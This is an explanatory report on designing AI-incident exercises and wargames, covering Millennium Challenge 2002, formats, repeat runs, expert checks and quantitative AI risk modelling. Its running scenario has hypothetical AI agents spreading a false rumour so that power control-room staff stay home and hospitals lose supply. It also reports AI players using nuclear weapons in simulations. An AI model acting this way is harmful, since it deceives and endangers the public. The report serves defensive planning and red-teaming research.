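Kernan answered the criticism at a Pentagon briefing in September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Van Riper had treated Millennium Challenge as an exercise when it was mainly an experiment. The organisers wanted to test concepts such as a standing headquarters that a commander could take over in a crisis, which required certain events to happen. Some transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If the red team had contaminated the landing area with chemical weapons, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the organisers could do neither. Kernan regretted using the words "free play".

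He also argued that the sinking resulted partly from how the simulation was set up. The real ships had to stay in designated lanes near the American coast. The computer copied their positions, so the simulated fleet ended up close to the enemy's shore instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy would normally fight. The organisers had also switched off some of the simulated ships' defences because the defences kept attacking civilian traffic.

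These are good reasons not to treat the sinking as a forecast, and the need to use the troops justified putting the ships back. But Kernan also insisted that the organisers had not decided the outcome in advance. The official report contradicts him, stating in a passage Zenko quotes that the control team constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted". Blue's later victories are therefore very weak evidence that the concepts would defeat a resourceful enemy.

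The official report supports Van Riper on the central point, though he was not neutral. He distrusted the concepts before the exercise began, and Zenko thinks popular accounts rely too heavily on his version.

The blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, called the attack a disaster that had taught everyone a great lesson, and he later set up at least 20 red teams in other commands. The written record was less useful. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the official report described the loss of the carrier group as "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper's report remained secret until the government declassified part of it in 2024.

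### Free play inside a fixed timetable

Many AI exercises have to fit around the schedule of someone like a minister. Suppose the regional health minister can join the laboratory exercise from 13:00 to 14:00, to practise deciding whether to evacuate a hospital. By noon, the opposing team has lost interest in hospitals and is concentrating on the control room. The organisers could order the team to return to the hospital, or quietly rule that its latest moves had failed.

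It would be better to stop the free play at 12:45, record the position it had reached, and announce a new starting position for the minister's hour. Analysts can then report the morning's search for new routes separately from the minister's hour, which is a rehearsal. Kernan said at the Pentagon briefing that he would rather test concepts in simulation alone, where organisers can stop, reset and try again without wasting the troops' time.

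An open reset also keeps the records accurate. The red team in Millennium Challenge was told that it could not use chemical weapons because its commander would not do such a thing and because a proper reply would involve information too secret for the exercise. Kernan publicly gave a third reason, a lack of time. Refusing an action for lack of time is no evidence about whether it would work or whether a real opponent would try it, so the log should state the actual reason.

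Organisers must also decide how much of the timetable to tell the opposing team. A team that doesn't know about the minister's visit may ruin the session by accident, but one that does can time its moves to exploit the visit, as Kernan suspected Van Riper of doing. The simplest answer is to tell both teams which hour is fixed and rule that nothing done in that hour counts in the free play.

### How many runs are enough?

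Participants in a single session may miss a route because nobody starts the conversation that would lead to it, so organisers repeat their exercises. RAND ran its Robot Insurgency game four times and its Societal Warfare game seven times. If participants would raise a particular route in 10% of runs, the chance of it coming up at least once is 34% in four runs (1 − 0.9⁴) and 52% in seven. An organiser would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of hearing it.

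Even if no one raises a route in seven runs, that is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. This calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes the runs are independent. The same designers usually write the briefing for every run, so if it leads people away from the power supply once, it will probably do so in all seven. They also tend to invite similar people, such as the analysts in Robot Insurgency, so a route that only engineers would think of may rarely come up.

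Suppose instead that the route occurs only to people who have worked in a control room. Half of all organisers invite such a person to every session, and the route comes up in 20% of those sessions. The other half never invite one, and the route never comes up. The average is still 10% per run, but the chance that the route comes up at least once in seven runs falls from 52% to 40%. Organisers in the second group have no chance of finding it however many runs they hold, but inviting such a person to a single session would give them a 20% chance.

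Repetition can also make an unscripted route look more common than it is, because designers often adjust a scenario between runs. If they add a hint about the control room after the third session, analysts should count that route as unscripted only in the first three.

### Implausible stories

A common objection to open games, which has some merit, is that they produce implausible stories. In free play, one odd ruling leads to another, and after several turns the game may have little to do with the world the players work in. With a script, reviewers can at least remove implausible events before play begins.

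However, people also say "that would never happen" when a result embarrasses them. Jones writes that an adjudicator in Millennium Challenge decided that the attack on the fleet would not have happened in real warfare. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) describes a worse case. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played a wargame in which several of their carriers sank. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the senior officers who had planned the operation, and Japan then lost carriers in the real battle. Midway is a good reason not to let the owner of a plan decide whether an attack on it is plausible. It doesn't prove that umpires should accept every result, because people remember the rejected results that came true and forget the many that deserved rejection.

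*Utopia or Oblivion?* (Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, 2023) reports a useful test from the futures researcher Jairus Grove, who holds that an imagined future must start from what exists or could exist. An analyst can apply this test to each step of a route separately. For example, if a game ends with an absurd war but includes the sound observation that nobody had arranged cover for the control room, the analyst can discard the war and keep the observation.

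A route can also look implausible in hindsight because people acted on the exercise to prevent it. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban cite American wargames that reportedly forecast a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If governments responded by strengthening Taiwan and an invasion later failed, that would not show that the games had been wrong. Likewise, if the power operator arranges emergency cover after the laboratory exercise, a false alert may never empty the control room.

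### Checking routes after play

Because players have to decide quickly, it makes sense to let them propose doubtful routes and have other specialists check them later. The organisers should choose people who neither played nor helped with the design, and who don't work for anyone who would be embarrassed by the answer. For each route, the notetaker writes the steps as short sentences. A specialist in the relevant field then answers three questions about each step:

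- Could this happen, and if not, what prevents it?
- Did people in your field already know about it?
- Does anyone have a plan for it?

For the control-room route, a power engineer from another region could say how many absences would matter, and someone who studies rumours could judge whether a quarter of a shift is a reasonable guess. One of them, or a third person, must also read the whole chain to check the links between steps. The organisers then compare the route with the lists the designers wrote before play.

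The most useful finding will often be a route that everybody in the field knew about but nobody had a plan for, because the region can start working on it right away.

A specialist's check tests only the assumption he examines. After the attack in Millennium Challenge, a retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare estimated the damage to each ship. The organisers then discovered that the simulated fleet had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed every hit by those missiles, and Van Riper reports that this saved one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. That is good evidence that this fault did not decide the battle, but it doesn't address Kernan's objection that the fleet should have been far out at sea, which would have needed a separate check.

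If the specialists confirm a serious new route to harm, the organisers should not publish it in full. They can give the details to the hospital or power company that can close it, and publish only what protection is needed, such as emergency cover for control rooms during a health scare. They should also agree on a date to review what they have withheld. Van Riper told Jones that, sadly, some of the lessons of Millennium Challenge "were never shared".

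## Choosing and combining formats for a joint AI exercise

A regional government that asks "are we ready for an AI incident?" could be asking any of several questions, each of which needs a different exercise. It might want to know what decisions it would have to make during an incident, or how a problem with hospital records could spread to the power supply. If it already has a plan, it might want to know whether an opponent could defeat it, or whether the night shift could carry it out as quickly as the day shift.

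The UK armed forces opened the Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub in March 2024. According to its booklet *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* (2025), staff and the sponsor first agree on a research question, confirm that a game can answer it, and write down what they expect to find. They then design the game around the data they will need. The format may be anything from a facilitated discussion to a full wargame between opposing sides.

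### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Format | Wrong format when |
|---|---|---|
| Map an unfamiliar problem | Seminar game | The sponsor needs to know whether an action would work |
| Connect steps across domains | Matrix game | An important field has nobody at the table, or the sponsor wants a forecast |
| Test a plan against an opponent | Free play | There is no plan yet, or the control team can't rule on the fields involved |
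| Rehearse a procedure or compare groups | Scripted exercise | Nobody yet knows what a good response looks like |

An exercise in the wrong format usually still produces lively discussion and a long report, so the mistake is easy to miss. As a quick check, organizers can use the definition of a wargame in NATO's wargaming handbook, which has three elements: players make decisions, the game's mechanics create friction, and players receive feedback on the results of their decisions. A seminar game whose second turn is written in advance lacks this feedback, so it cannot show that a plan works.

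The supply of data and experts also limits the choice of format. Selway notes that rigid games need more data, while confidence in the results of freer games depends on having the right players and experts. A joint AI exercise often lacks both. Little data exists on how AI agents behave in a hospital, for example, and power engineers are hard to recruit. When specialists are scarce, it is probably better to cover two fields with them than four with people who lack the expertise.

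An exercise that compares methods needs fixed events. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a tabletop exercise to compare three ways of analysing a simulated AI-enabled influence operation. Analysts would study incidents one at a time, start with who was responsible, or use the paper's own framework for recognising a coordinated campaign. All would receive the same staged injects, and measures would include how often they blamed someone too early. This is a sensible use of a script, but the paper reports no results yet.

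### A sequence for the laboratory scenario

A region that needs all four answers could use the formats one after another. The design below is based on each format's strengths and weaknesses and still needs a trial.

It begins with the two-hour seminar game, after which the specialists still don't know who may order the records system offline, which hospitals need guaranteed power or how to reach the laboratory directly. The organisers spend the next few weeks finding what answers they can. They learn, for example, that the hospitals' duty manager may order the system offline at any hour, so the group needn't discuss that again. They carry forward the remaining issues, along with every link between fields that nobody is responsible for.

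In the matrix game, players turn those issues into actions. The player representing the AI agents tries to use the false alert to cause staff absences. When the power specialist proposes moving the hospitals to the protected line, the public health specialist objects that the switch would stop the laboratory's machines. The seminar listed the laboratory call and the guaranteed supply separately, but the group can now see that one may prevent the other. The organisers pass on each chain of events, including those the dice cut short, as a few short sentences with the spread of estimates at every step.

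Somebody then has to write a plan, because neither session produces one that an opponent could attack. Suppose the specialists agree on these points:

- The duty manager takes the records system offline.
- Public health telephones the laboratory before any hospital moves to the protected line.
- Control-room staff hear from their own supervisor before the public hears anything.
- Six off-duty operators agree to cover absences.
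- The region announces the result of the laboratory's check at noon.

The opposing team in the free play receives a copy of the plan. A real opponent might never see it, but the region learns more from the harsher test. The team notices the promise of news at noon and spreads its claim of a cover-up at 11:55, when officials have no time to respond. It also has someone phone the public health office posing as the laboratory. The regional team believes the caller and announces the wrong result.

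Afterwards the specialists drop the noon deadline and decide to trust only calls they make themselves to a number on a printed list. They keep the early message to the control room and the list of off-duty operators, but they keep the second list partly because the control team ruled that four of the six operators would answer their phones. The organisers therefore pass on the revised plan with the rulings each part depended on.

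A scripted exercise can replace some of those rulings with measurements. When the script calls for cover, the power operator telephones the six people. If only two answer, the ruling was too generous and the specialists have to revise the plan again. Day and night shifts receive the same injects at the same intervals, so the organisers can also compare how long each shift takes to warn the control room. The region could later practise single tasks, such as the laboratory call, in a drill. *Crisis Exercises*, which compares the terms official bodies use, shows that FEMA classes drills as operations-based exercises, separate from discussions and games.

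The four sessions would take each specialist about 15 hours, assuming five hours of free play and four for the scripted exercise. Many regions won't get that much time. With only two sessions, it would make sense to hold the seminar, write a plan, and then have a small opposing team attack it. Rehearsal can wait, because practising a plan before it has been tested may only teach people to carry out its mistakes faster.

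#### How the first session can limit the rest

The sequence has a serious weakness because each exercise builds on the one before it. The opening scenario begins with a fault in hospital records, so the seminar lists problems with records, the matrix game links those problems, the plan addresses the links, and the opposing team attacks that plan. If the real danger was in the telephone network and nobody at the seminar worked in telephones, four exercises could pass without anyone mentioning it. The final report might then describe four sessions that all pointed to the same problem, even though they agreed because of one designer's choice of opening scenario.

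*Thumb on the scale* cites a warning from Downes-Martin that methods which assume people already understand a situation prevent them from discovering anything new about it. Organisers assume a little more understanding at each stage of the sequence, and by the time they write a script they are assuming a great deal.

Several precautions would help:

- Each session includes at least two people who did not attend the previous one and have not read its report.
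- The organisers keep a list of the issues they dropped, and ask the newcomers whether any deserves another look.
- The opposing team may ignore the plan and attack something else.
- A second seminar group starts from a different event, such as a power failure with no known cause.

The last precaution takes only two hours and is probably the most valuable. If both groups identify the shortage of control-room staff, the organisers have better reason to build a plan around it. If the second group talks mainly about telephones, the organisers learn that the opening scenario was steering the discussion. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub's framework includes a similar check, in which reviewers look for bias by asking how diverse and credible the scenarios were.

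Newcomers need a briefing, though, and may reopen questions that the group has settled. A hospital and a power company also build trust more easily if the same people keep meeting. Replacing a few participants each time seems a fair compromise.

#### Programmes that come close

As of October 2026, no published programme appears to have taken one AI scenario through all four formats. CISA's pair of exercises comes closest, moving from a discussion to a draft playbook and then a test of the draft. That covers the beginning and part of the end of the sequence, but nobody played an opponent trying to defeat the playbook.

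RAND's plan to give future Robot Insurgency players a finished playbook would add a similar second stage. Dstl also advises following a matrix game with a more structured one, but does not report on a series that did so. The UK wargaming hub has the necessary range of formats and is working to identify themes that recur across its games. But its published framework covers a single game, from the sponsor's request to the final report, and does not explain how the results of a discussion should shape a later wargame.

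Selway sees no reason designers can't combine different kinds of game, so the lack of examples may reflect cost. A fair trial would give two similar regions 15 hours each. One region would run the sequence and the other a series of seminars. A new opposing team could then attack both regions' plans.

### From a route in play to an AI test

In the matrix game, the player representing the AI agents spread a rumour that kept control-room staff at home. A person thought of the rumour, and a dice roll determined that it worked. Even if an AI model had played the agents, the game would have shown only that the model could propose this route, because the adjudicator would still have decided whether it worked. The route is therefore a hypothesis, and a separate test is needed to find out whether a real AI system could carry out its part.

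To prepare that test, the organisers can write the route as a series of claims, each specific enough to be wrong:

1. An AI system can write a rumour that many control-room staff believe even after their supervisor has denied it.
2. Staff who believe the rumour stay at home.
3. The operator cannot find replacements for the afternoon.
4. With that many people missing, the hospitals lose their supply.

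Only the first claim depends on what an AI system can do. The power operator can check the third and fourth claims in a day and should do so before anyone pays for an AI test. If the control room can run safely with half its staff, the route fails at the last step, however persuasive the rumour is.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, describe a more formal way to take this step. They split a scenario into stages and estimate the chance of each without AI. They then choose evidence about AI capabilities relevant to each stage and ask experts how much the AI would change the estimate. A computer simulation combines the estimates, including the experts' uncertainty about them.

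#### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose specialists estimate that a rumour written by people has a 10% chance of fooling enough staff and, after an AI test, that one written with AI has a 30% chance. They estimate the chances of the other three steps at 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The route then has a 1% chance of success without AI (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) and a 3% chance with it. The region needs the estimate without AI, because otherwise it might blame AI for the whole 3%.

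Now suppose the list of off-duty operators lowers the chance that the operator cannot find replacements from 40% to 10%. The probability of the route with AI falls to 0.75%, which is lower than it was with neither AI nor the list. The region can arrange this itself by asking six people to keep their phones on, whereas it can't make an AI company change its model.

The same calculation could mislead if AI also makes attacks cheaper. Three attempts, each with a 0.75% chance of success, would carry more risk than one attempt with a 1% chance. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker separately from the chance of success. A game with one opposing team does not help estimate either number.

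#### Choosing the test

Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI systems, because they are cheap and work for many models. They choose only benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, and an organiser would have to confirm that this is still true. They also require the tasks to resemble the step in question, and there may be no benchmark that resembles persuading tired shift workers.

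The alternatives are red-teaming, in which experts try to make an AI system do something harmful, and an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. In an uplift study of the rumour, two groups could write about an invented outbreak, one with an AI system and one without. Volunteers who work shifts would read what the groups wrote, along with an official denial, and say whether they would go to work. They would know the outbreak was invented, so their answers would be only a rough guide to what staff would do in a real one.

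Murray and colleagues consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive evidence, but say they are expensive and quickly go out of date because each result applies to a particular model. If today's system fails the test, the region should keep the route on file and set a date to test it again.

#### Can specialists catch a wrong estimate?

Murray and colleagues tested their expert review by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to assess, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was one expert in one field. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), likewise had a single specialist review each of its estimates of risk without AI. A route through hospitals and a control room needs reviewers from several fields, because a power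 engineer who would spot a false staffing figure might accept a false one about laboratories. An organiser could test each reviewer by planting a wrong number in that reviewer's own field.

Splitting a route into ever smaller steps doesn't always improve the estimates. Murray and colleagues warn that experts may each imagine a different way for a step to happen, so their combined figures describe no coherent scenario. The researchers stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This is awkward for games, where such branches are often the interesting part. The simplest solution is to write each branch as a separate route.

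The method also has a limited range. Murray and colleagues have tested it most on cyberattacks and do not claim that it suits diffuse risks with effects that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The opposing team's actual goal, a slow loss of trust in the regional government, is probably too diffuse for the method, though a power failure by evening is probably definite enough.

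### What makes an exercise good?

Researchers have rarely tested exercise designs against each other, so the main evidence on quality is expert opinion. *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (Wallace, Bollfrass and colleagues, preprint 2024, peer-reviewed journal 2025) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning the others' views. The 16 participants, who were researchers and professionals, identified 40 features of discussion-based exercises in the first round and agreed on 29 of them after two more rounds.

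The experts considered clear objectives, good facilitation and good debriefing critical. They agreed that fidelity (how closely an exercise imitates reality) and the explicit use of decision-making tools were not essential. An organiser with a small budget should therefore pay for an experienced facilitator and an extra half hour of debriefing before buying mock news broadcasts. In an AI exercise, the facts a decision depends on, such as how long the laboratory's machines take to restart, still have to be right.

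Agreement among 16 experts does not show that exercises with these features teach people more. Wallace and colleagues studied discussion-based exercises, so their results apply most directly to seminar games and discussed scripts, and less directly to free play, which depends much more on secret moves and rulings. Daniel Epstein, who ran the experiment with AI judges, co-wrote the study, so his support for its conclusions in *Thumb on the scale* is not independent.

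The experts disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have, how actively facilitators should take part, and how accountable participants should be for their decisions. The disagreement over sponsors is especially relevant to a joint exercise, where the sponsor may also own the plan.

#### Validity and the sponsor

Wargamers who study validity give the sponsor a large role. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), by a working group of the Military Operations Research Society, an American professional body, lists four necessary but insufficient conditions for a valid game. The sponsor's objectives must suit a game and drive its design, the players must play the game as designed, the reporting must be honest and complete, and the sponsor must accept the game as valid. The group treated utility separately and noted that utility can be negative, meaning a game can leave its sponsor worse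 off.

Millennium Challenge 2002 would have trouble meeting the second condition, because the organisers changed how freely the opposing team could act during play. The fourth condition is an odd test of quality, because a regional government may accept a game in which its plan succeeds and find reasons to reject one in which it fails. The working group was aware of this danger. According to *Thumb on the scale*, it contrasted valid games with those that look sound but mislead the person who relies on them.

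At the UK hub, the sponsor approves the game's design and data collection plan, then receives preliminary findings to validate within 48 to 72 hours. The hub also applies a set of checks called the Wargaming Evidence Framework Approach from design through to the report. Staff use it to decide what quality, validity and confidence the game needs, and later to assess whether the results met those requirements. They keep unverified first impressions separate from findings produced by the planned analysis. A small joint exercise could easily do the same by labelling what people say in the closing discussion as impressions.

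Sponsors should have much more say over the question than over the answer. In the laboratory sequence, the regional government could correct factual errors in the draft report, but the organisers would publish each correction beside the original. The booklet describes how the hub's checks are supposed to work but includes no measure of how much they improve its games.

#### The case for controlled repeats

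A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames meant for analysis should be much more like experiments. The writers say most of the supposedly analytic games they reviewed had too few control runs and did not properly account for error. They illustrate the problem with their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute.

In the first version, the states set their own agendas and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second version, the writers gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The writers suggest that the goals in a game may cause escalation more than the AI model's own tendencies do.

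They ran each version only a few times and accept that they can't rule out the other explanation. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of its simulations, but his game gave players goals and a menu of actions, while the War on the Rocks players at first had no set goals and could write their own moves. Nobody knows which difference mattered. Also, if Red kept its new weapons in the third War on the Rocks version, the writers never tested the goal without them.

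A joint exercise can use the same idea on a small scale by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the organisers run the laboratory free play six times. In three runs the opposing team must destroy confidence in the government, and in the other three it chooses its own goal. The power supply fails in all three runs with the assigned goal and in none of the others. If the goal made no difference, the chance of all three failures falling in that group would be 1 in 20. With only two failures, both with the assigned goal, the chance would be 1 in 5, which is too high to support a conclusion.

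The organisers would also have to keep the players' experience and the method of adjudication as similar as possible, since free rulings alone changed many results in Epstein's experiment. Six comparable groups of hospital and power staff are very hard to find. With AI players, the War on the Rocks writers expect hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months. But every run of one model has the same biases, so more runs make the answer more precise but not more accurate. Comparing different models and prompts can reveal some of those biases, and the writers also want to check the results against something outside the model.

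They agree with critics that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight a war. The same limit applies to the laboratory game. A thousand AI runs could show how a model tries to frighten a region, but the power operator would still have to call six people to learn how many of them answer the telephone.
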